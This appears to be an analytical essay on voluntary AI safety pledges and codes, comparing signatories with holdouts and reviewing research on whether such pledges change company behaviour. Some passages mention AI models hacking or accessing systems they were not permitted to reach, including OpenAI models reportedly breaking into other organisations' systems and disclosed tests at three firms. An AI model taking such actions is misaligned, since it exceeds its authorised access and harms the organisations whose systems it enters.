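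Suppose ten firms build the same product, and a government learns privately that seven would sign a pledge. If it invites all ten, newspapers report three refusals, but if it invites only the seven, it can truthfully announce that every company at the ceremony signed. The same seven firms sign the same pledge either way. Outsiders also cannot tell firms that refused in private from firms that were never asked, so a missing name shows only that the company did not sign. Inviting only some firms does not prove that the government is hiding refusals, since a government in a hurry may start with the best-known companies. The safest check is to compare the signatories with all the firms that build the product, invited or not.

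The five cases below differ in how much of this the public could see.

| Pledge or code | Whom the convenor brought in | Notable absentees | Reason they gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House AI commitments, 2023–24 | Seven companies, then eight more, then Apple | xAI | None in public | 16 signatories |
| Canada's generative AI code, 2023 | Mostly Canadian companies and research institutes | Shopify | Canada needs builders, not referees | The code went ahead, but the law meant to follow it failed |
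| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies from several regions | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Apple | None in public | Four more companies joined later |
| UK code on AI and copyright, 2023–24 | AI companies and rightsholders | No single holdout | The two sides could not agree | No text |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Technology executives, investors and officials | Microsoft, Amazon | Unclear | Six signatories |

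### Lists that grew without a public refusal

President Biden brought together the first seven companies in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test new models before release, with outside experts taking part, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it. Finally, they promised to publish each model's abilities and limits and to develop ways, such as watermarks, to show users that AI had made something.

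Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. Because companies were added in groups, each announcement had its own complete list. xAI, which Elon Musk unveiled in the month of the first announcement, never joined.

The terms also gave companies little reason to refuse. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could sign without changing how it handled the products it already sold.

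The governments of the UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company that signed promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. No company publicly refused, probably in part because each would set its own thresholds. The signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and included one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI.

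DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, was little known outside its field in May 2024, and the organisers may not have thought to ask it to sign. Eight months later it released a model that competed with the best American ones. A list of signatories that covers most of an industry at signing can therefore lack an important developer within a year, even if no company has withdrawn or refused to sign.

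### Shopify objects in public

Canada published its code for advanced generative AI in September 2023, after a short consultation on a draft that August. Signatories, who included BlackBerry, Cohere, OpenText and Telus, accepted broad principles on safety, fairness, transparency and human oversight. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, wrote on social media that he would not support the code. "We don't need more referees in Canada. We need more builders," he wrote, and suggested that Canada let other countries regulate.

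Lütke's complaint about referees is a weak objection to the code itself, since nobody enforces a voluntary code. It makes much better sense as an attack on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill then before Parliament, because the government had presented the code as a bridge to that bill. Refusing to sign gave him publicity for his argument and carried no legal penalty.

His refusal hardly changed the code's coverage, because Shopify was mainly a user of AI, and the leading developers of large models were elsewhere. It did show that one of Canada's best-known technology companies opposed the government's approach, which its absence from the list of signatories would not have shown. The code went ahead and gained more signatories. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, for reasons that had little to do with Shopify, but the code, meant as a stopgap until the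 law passed, remained in place.

### The copyright talks that ended without a text

In 2023 the UK government asked its Intellectual Property Office to arrange a code on the use of copyrighted works to train AI. The talks included both sides of the dispute, among them the BBC, the British Library, the Financial Times, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Stability AI. Under the proposed bargain, an AI company that committed to the code could expect rightsholders to offer it a reasonable licence. The government said it might legislate if the talks failed.

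In February 2024 the UK government announced that its working group on copyright and AI "will not be able to agree an effective voluntary code". No single organisation had to walk out or refuse for the talks to fail. Rightsholders wanted control over the use of their work and payment for it, while AI companies wanted wide access to training material, and neither side needed the code badly enough to give way. Rightsholders could sue or lobby Parliament, and the companies could train their models in countries with looser copyright rules. The threat of legislation did not help much, because each side could hope that the law would favour it.

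The dispute then moved to Parliament. In December 2024 the government consulted on a proposal to let AI companies copy works unless the rightsholder had opted out. Many artists and publishers bitterly opposed the proposal.

The UK government was the only one of the five convenors to put organisations with directly opposed interests in the same drafting group, and the only one to end up with nothing to sign. It could have produced a text by inviting only the AI companies, as the White House did for its pledges, but that text would have been of little use to authors, whose works it would have concerned.

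### Six signatures at a White House lunch

The American pledge of September 2026 has two names. The document Trump posted on his social network is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and other commentators call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use the new term.

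*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) identifies the other person as House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then consulted Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent a draft round before the lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests. This was therefore more like one company collecting signatures from others than a multistakeholder process, although administration officials reportedly helped shape the wording.

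Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the signatories accepted:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
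3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text sets no deadline or penalty, and leaves open whether lawmakers should eventually write the measures into law. Trump described the accord as "morally binding".

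| Position | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Signed | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Attended the lunch and did not sign, though they build or host large AI models | Amazon, Microsoft |
| Expected at the lunch but mainly in chips, software or security | AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir, Palo Alto Networks, ServiceNow |
| Not among the guests named in advance | Apple, IBM, Cohere, the Chinese developers, and any public-interest group, union or university |

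The last two rows rely on *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, for which Isenstadt and Curi (2026) obtained the list of people who had accepted. Every guest they named was an executive, an investor or a public official. No consumer or civil liberties group seems to have been there, so none could walk out as nine signatories did in 2015.

It is unclear why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Both have signed other voluntary pledges, including the 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments. In March 2026 both also pledged to meet their AI data centres' energy needs without shifting the cost to consumers, according to BingX's *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge*. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) presented that pledge as a major victory.

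Timing might explain the absence in September, since a company's lawyers might want more than a few days to consider a promise to create an independent board committee. Amazon also sent its founder, Jeff Bezos, who is no longer its chief executive. Or the two companies may not have wanted to adopt a rival's text. These are guesses, and neither company has to explain itself.

The six signatures still cover most of the accord's purpose. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the strongest public models, all signed. The gap is larger in deployment because Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign, sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services as well as building their own.

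Zuckerberg's part in the accord also helps explain why Meta refused the EU's code. Meta had complained that the code went beyond the AI Act. The accord goes much further beyond federal law, which requires none of the four layers, so Meta evidently doesn't object in principle to voluntary commitments that exceed the law. The main difference is that the AI Office interprets the EU code and measures companies against it, while under the accord each signatory judges its own performance. Zuckerberg may also have changed his mind about safety practices in the meantime. By September, Meta was one of three signatories that had disclosed tests in which their models accessed systems they should not have.

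### Governments that would not sign

Governments refuse pledges as well. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, some sixty countries and international bodies, including China, India and the EU, backed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the US and the UK declined. The British government thought the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal seriously enough with national security. The US gave no detailed reason, but Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there that too much regulation could kill the industry.

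The two governments refused for different reasons, much as the drone makers and the privacy groups did in 2016. A text with more on security might have won over the UK, but probably not the US.

The statement was not legally binding, so the other countries lost no legal commitments through the refusals. But they could no longer present it as the common position of the leading AI powers, because most of the leading developers are American. A government's agreement, unlike a company's, can be a step towards a law or a treaty, so a government's refusal is a better clue than a company's to what will happen next. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump was still saying publicly that the US "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI.

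The next summit's declaration moved towards the American position. MeriTalk compared the 2026 New Delhi declaration with the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which had 28 signatories and focused on safety. The New Delhi text stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", in line with the Trump administration's views, and the US signed it. The Paris refusal may have contributed to the change, but the host country and the general political mood had also changed.

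### Quick promises and cheap credit

Speed is the easiest advantage of a pledge to demonstrate. The first seven companies made their promises in July 2023, while California's law on the most capable models, known as frontier models, took effect in January 2026. The 2026 accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week.

Pledges can also help companies do things that none of them wants to do alone. If Anthropic pays for outside audits and its rivals don't, it is at a disadvantage. A shared promise reduces that worry even if it is hard to enforce, because each company can complain publicly when another falls behind. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", though one that leaves other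 questions open.

The best argument for pledges is that lawmakers can copy them. The companies that made the 2023 pledges intended them to last until regulation covering much the same issues took effect. California law now requires the safety frameworks promised in the Seoul commitments.

Critics answer that a pledge gives companies credit before they have earned it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that on the day OpenAI signed the accord, the New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed safety concerns from their own staff. Some months later, OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, still said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and also signed, called the accord only "a start".

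That credit can help opponents of legislation. Trump opposes a federal AI law, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in the absence of one. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch misuse of AI, but did not mention the FTC, which is best placed to act if a company breaks its pledge.

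The objection is strongest when a company promises to do what it already does. It is weaker against the accord's outside audit, which would cost money and could embarrass the company. But the signatories set no date for the first audit, so a company could postpone it for years without openly breaking its pledge, and the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

### What state laws now require of everyone

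A year to the day before the White House lunch, California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and it places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on or around 1 January 2027. All three laws apply whether or not a company has signed a pledge.

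The table matches the main pledged practices with these laws. The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the Illinois details come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Practice | Where companies pledged it | What the state laws require |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul, 2024 | Large developers must publish one in California now and in New York from January 2027 |
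| Report on a model's uses, limits and risks | White House, 2023 | In California, a report with each new frontier model, including the risk assessment if the developer is large |
| Tell the government about dangers | White House, 2023 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Protect unreleased model weights | White House, 2023 | In California, describe the protection in the framework and then follow it |
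| Let outsiders check | White House, 2023 and 2026 | Annual independent audits of large developers in Illinois from 2028. California requires them only to disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Have an independent board committee | White House, 2026 | California requires a description of internal governance, but no particular committee |

Microsoft's revenue is far above $500 million, so if it trains a model over the computing threshold, California requires it to publish a framework and report serious incidents, even though it did not sign the accord. The same applies to xAI, which never joined the 2023 commitments, and to Meta, which refused to sign the EU code. A large developer can no longer keep its methods to itself by refusing a pledge to publish a framework.

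The laws also changed how much signing adds. When the six companies accepted outside audits in September 2026, Illinois had already made annual audits compulsory from 2028. The audit pledge was therefore mostly a promise to do sooner, though with no deadline, what large developers would soon have to do anyway. The promise of an independent board committee was more original.

Some pledged practices remain voluntary under these laws. The Seoul signatories promised not to release a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. California lets each developer set its own thresholds and does not itself ban such a release. However, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about following it. None of the three laws covers the 2023 promise on watermarks, but the EU's labelling rules now cover similar practices.

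California's penalties are small. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales, far below the AI Act's 3 per cent. A rich company could treat the fine as a cost of doing business, but it would also have a public finding against it, which it would not face for declining a White House invitation to sign a pledge.

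The state laws may not last. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). It was still a proposal when AGORA collected it in July. If Congress passed such a measure without imposing comparable duties, publishing a safety framework would again be optional in the US, and a large developer could avoid it by refusing to sign.

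## Whether signatories behave better than holdouts, and how the public judges a missing name

Signatories and holdouts are hard to compare because each company chooses whether to sign. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord, but that alone is not evidence that they take less care than the six companies that did.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose 100 firms make the same product. Fifty are careful and have two serious incidents a year each, while the other fifty are careless and have ten each. Half the firms sign a code.

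| Who signs | What the code changes | Incidents per signatory | Incidents per holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 careful firms, 10 careless | Nothing | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| 10 careful firms, 40 careless | Nothing | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 careful firms, 40 careless | Signatories have a quarter fewer incidents | 6.3 | 3.6 |

In the first row, careful firms sign more readily, perhaps because they already meet the code's terms. The convenor could truthfully announce that signatories have fewer than half as many incidents as holdouts, although the code has changed nothing. In the second row, the code also has no effect, but signatories look worse because careless firms have signed to deflect criticism. In the third row, the code prevents 105 incidents a year, but signatories still have a worse record than holdouts.

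Comparing each firm with its own earlier record helps with this selection problem. In the third row, it would show signatories improving from 8.4 incidents to 6.3 while holdouts stayed the same. It can still mislead if the firms that sign were already improving, or if holdouts quietly copy the code. TrustLab had no earlier figures to use when it compared Twitter with the platforms that stayed in the EU disinformation code.

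### Dirtier firms joined the chemical industry's code

The classic study of whether signatories behave better concerns American chemical companies. Public opinion of the industry collapsed in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, which every member had to adopt. But one of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Firms set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

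King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with non-members using US government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. The sample had about 1,500 firms with 3,606 facilities. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level they estimated was normal for its size and branch of the industry, so a plant did not count as dirty merely because it was big.

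Firms that were dirty for their size and branch were more likely to be members in 1990. About 8.6 per cent of the firms belonged. King and Lenox estimate that raising a firm's emissions by one standard deviation would have increased its chance of membership from that level to about 12 per cent. Well-known firms and firms in more polluting branches also joined more often. King and Lenox suggest that dirty firms had the most to learn from other members and the most to gain from "informal insurance" against lawsuits and campaigners.

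The members then improved slightly more slowly than the non-members, by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of cutting toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members.

King and Lenox were cautious about saying that membership did harm. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it could easily miss an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The codes also covered more than toxic emissions. Still, none of the tests showed members improving faster than non-members, which was the programme's aim.

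The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that Responsible Care helped by turning campaigners' attention to the firms outside it. If so, staying out was more uncomfortable than joining, and the code did more to change the holdouts than the signatories.

### Expulsion, inspection and a firm's past record

In 2003, Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade association programmes, including the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, and found that programmes willing to expel members for breaking the rules were better at avoiding an influx of dirtier firms. The White House accord of 2026 has no penalties, so the comparison suggests that a careless company could sign it as easily as a careful one.

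Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied when firms keep promises to police themselves, using American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these facilities had promised to look for their own violations and report them. Those that had promised were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. They were less likely to follow through if they had a poor compliance record.

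For a convenor, this means that a careless company's signature is probably worth the least, even though that company most needs to change its conduct. It is also a reason to prefer the EU's arrangement, in which the AI Office can investigate both signatories and holdouts, to a pledge that nobody monitors.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly concludes that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the better ones often use outside checkers. Responsible Care moved in that direction. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties verify. In the same article, Lenox credited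 the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

The comparison with AI has limits. A chemical firm that rejected Responsible Care could not belong to the trade association, so it had no vote in the industry's main lobby, though Nash points out that it could still benefit from the lobbying. An AI company can refuse a pledge and remain in any industry body.

### How companies kept their White House promises

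King and Lenox could use government records of each plant's emissions. Nobody collects similar records for AI developers, so researchers score what companies publish about themselves.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of a pledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. They then searched for documents from each of the 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own published material showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

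The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Meta and Amazon both scored 67 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, though a company might have good security and prefer not to describe it.

Some of the points were easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks on watermarking, in many cases because they made no audio or images to mark. Every company also got a point for belonging to a government consortium, whether or not it shared anything there. But the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, so the scores probably miss things they did in private.

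The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act before the scoring, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already fitted the first group's business better. That would be another selection effect, among the signatories themselves. The promises may also have suited some firms badly. Scale AI and Palantir, for example, had less reason than OpenAI to publish rules for guarding the weights of a leading model.

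Wang and colleagues did not score any company that had stayed out, so their results do not show whether xAI, which never joined, behaved worse. The results also cannot show how much a signatory would have done anyway.

### Meta and xAI beside the full signatories

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes companies that signed all, part or none of the EU code for general-purpose AI. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Overall scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The July 2025 scores come from the institute's earlier *AI Safety Index* (2025), which appeared before the Commission listed any signatories.

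| Company | EU code | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | 1.76 | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Mistral | Signed | Not rated | 0.33 | F | F | D- |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 1.23 | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
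| Meta | Refused | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not signed | 0.62 | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | Not rated | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F | D- |

In 2026 the four full signatories averaged 1.82 and the four companies that signed nothing averaged 0.89. As evidence for the code, these figures are misleading in the same way as the first row of the invented example, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already well ahead in July 2025. Over the following year they gained 0.15 points on average, while Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek gained 0.21. That difference is too small to mean much, especially as the institute added two indicators and a new expert in the meantime, but it gives no sign that signing made companies improve faster.

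Signing also raises a company's grade directly, because two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether the company signed the EU code and whether it signed the Seoul commitments. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator. Some gave companies without a safety framework a little credit for having signed something, but one reviewer dismissed this.

Signing the code does not easily explain the difference between Meta and xAI. xAI signed the safety chapter and Meta did not, yet Meta has better grades for both safety frameworks and risk assessment. The reviewers noted that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its risk thresholds to release decisions, so the thresholds were effectively non-binding. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, xAI was still slightly ahead, with 1.17 to Meta's 1.10. Weaker planning explains at most part of xAI's later fall.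 Reviewers also gave it an F for current harms after people used Grok to make sexualised images, and it failed to answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition.

Meta improved after it refused to sign the code. The most likely reason is legal pressure, since California's rules and the AI Act apply to Meta regardless of what it signs. The institute links the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching deadlines in the US and the EU. When a binding law pushes signatories and holdouts in the same direction, the extra effect of signing is very hard to detect.

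Meta's framework was not obviously worse than other companies' when it refused to sign. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported on 17 July, the day before Meta announced its refusal, that Meta's score had risen from 14 to 22 per cent. The highest score was Anthropic's, at 35 per cent.

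More detailed scores from the same month show where Meta was weak. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), Meta had the highest mark of five companies, at 33 per cent, and xAI the lowest, at 5 per cent. Meta also came first in the institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), with 36 per cent, but last in the institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), with 15 per cent against Anthropic's 48. Governance here means who owns each risk, who decides and who checks, which the EU code's commitment on risk responsibilities also covers. Meta made a legal argument for refusing to sign, but it may have refused partly because it would have had to change more than its rivals, though this is a guess.

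Signatories do not consistently do better than holdouts on individual clauses. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight developers, Meta among them, whose policies set conditions for halting development. Amazon and Cohere, which signed the whole EU code, are not on that list, and neither is xAI. The 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which signed the code in full, and Meta, which refused it, had all watered down or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

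### Transparency scores

Ratings of openness are a better test of the code's transparency chapter, which xAI did not sign. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, models and users. Signatories of the EU code, counting xAI as one, averaged 11.2 points more than the rest.

Most of that gap comes from IBM, which scored 95. Without it, the signatories' lead falls to about 4 points. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to fuller disclosure about matters such as usage policies. Meta's score had halved in a year, to about 30, while xAI tied for last place with 14. Mistral, a full signatory, had lost more than two thirds of its earlier score. The scoring ended only a few months after companies began signing, so it shows little about the code's eventual effects.

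A later German comparison has more models and an even smaller gap. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, evaluated 39 language models for use in German public administration. Models from signatories of the EU code had an average transparency score of 27.6, compared with 26.3 for the others.

### What public documents cannot show

The Seoul commitments include one promise that anyone can check, to publish a safety framework. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, seven had signed at Seoul. Five of them had published a framework, but Mistral and Z.ai had broken the promise, as they still had not published one more than a year after the deadline. Neither of the two companies that had not signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had published one. Nine companies are too few to show whether the pledge had an effect.

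Most promises are harder to check. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot always tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. It leaves out spending on protecting model weights because companies seldom disclose it. Two secretive companies, one with good security and one that is careless, would look much the same, whether or not either had signed.

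Documents can also lack detail. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined descriptions of models and other material on Hugging Face. Of 1,394 descriptions that mentioned the AI Act, 1,128 contained only short statements about compliance and responsibility, mostly identifying who was responsible for complying but not how they did it. The study covered only English text on one platform, and companies can comply without naming the Act, so it doesn't show that the publishers were breaking the law.

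The EU code calls for outside evaluations, but even these leave room for doubt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers have considerable power over the contracts that set an evaluation's terms, so an evaluator's report might cover only what the developer agreed to open up.

OpenAI signed the whole EU code, including its deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but told the institute in its 2026 survey that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. Its answer may have concerned only its own framework, and OpenAI might report incidents without such a rule. Meta, which refused to sign the code, has undertaken in writing to give authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of models "as appropriate". That commitment is vague, but OpenAI said it had no written requirement of that kind.

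All these ratings use evidence from before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. No ratings published so far can show how signatories behave under enforcement.

### How much the public cares who takes part

Selection problems are easier to avoid when studying public opinion. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of the same institution, so differences between the groups' answers come from the descriptions.

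No survey experiment has tested how the public judges a technology code that a well-known group walked out of. The closest research is on international climate policy. *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) reports three survey experiments. In the first, people favoured involving civil society in making the rules. They wanted environmental groups and scientific institutions included, but not business.

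The other two experiments tested whether a change in participation matters more than participation itself. Bernauer and Gampfer report that acceptance fell when civil society groups were described as being shut out of existing arrangements and rose when they were described as being let in. People reacted more to these changes than to stable inclusion or exclusion. Gampfer (2013), in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, concluded that governments facing little public enthusiasm for ambitious climate policy could win support by involving civil society more.

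Later experiments on international organisations support parts of this. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* tested the effects of procedure and performance in four countries, covering bodies that deal with economics, security and climate, and found that both mattered. In Germany and the United States, Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017) varied how much authority an international body had, but this made little difference. According to the published version, *Does international pooling of authority affect the perceived legitimacy of global governance?*, people responded instead to how well they thought a body was run and performed.

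That last result is mildly encouraging for a convenor whose code has lost a signatory, since a good outcome may still win people over. It also fits Scharpf's and Schmidt's view that results and process both count. But the researchers told respondents about performance. Nobody can yet tell the public how well an AI code performs, so people may rely more on who supports it.

### From climate talks to a technology code

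*Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (2020) reports the experiment that most resembles a public refusal. Almost 10,000 people in three countries were shown statements about five international organisations from different sources. Statements by national governments and civil society groups changed people's opinions more than statements by the organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. If the same holds for codes, a convenor cannot easily repair the damage from a group's public letter by issuing a press release. On the same assumption, the nine signatories of the 2015 letter on facial recognition would have been more persuasive than NTIA's expression of disappointment.

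The climate experiments are only a limited guide to the facial recognition talks, because in the experiments somebody else excluded civil society, whereas the consumer groups chose to leave the talks and NTIA left them free to return. Some people might blame the groups for quitting, while others might accept their reason, that companies would not agree to require consent even for identifying strangers in the street. People's judgment probably depends on which account they hear first, and from whom.

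The experiments added or removed civil society as a whole, so they did not test how the public reacts when civil society groups disagree about a code. On drone privacy, for example, the Center for Democracy and Technology endorsed the text and the ACLU refused it. A person who trusts both has to decide which one to follow, and a person who has heard of neither may notice only that some privacy groups approved.

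The results for companies are weaker still. Since people in the first climate experiment did not want business involved, a company's absence might harm a code's reputation less than a public-interest group's. But an AI code is mostly about what companies do, and people who know Meta refused to sign might conclude either that the code is strict or that it lets Meta escape its rules. Nobody has tested which conclusion is more common.

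Most people will also never hear about a refusal. Neuner, who studied attitudes to private environmental standard-setting bodies with several kinds of member, first had to tell survey respondents what such bodies were. Experiments measure opinions minutes after people read a clear description, but the public learns of a missing signatory through a few news reports, if at all. The people who do notice are likely to be officials, journalists and lawyers, and none of these experiments shows how they react.

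If the climate findings do carry over, a code should lose more public trust when a consumer group joins the talks and walks out than when it never took part, because people reacted more to a group's removal than to a steady absence. A convenor who cares mainly about appearances would then do better to invite only companies.
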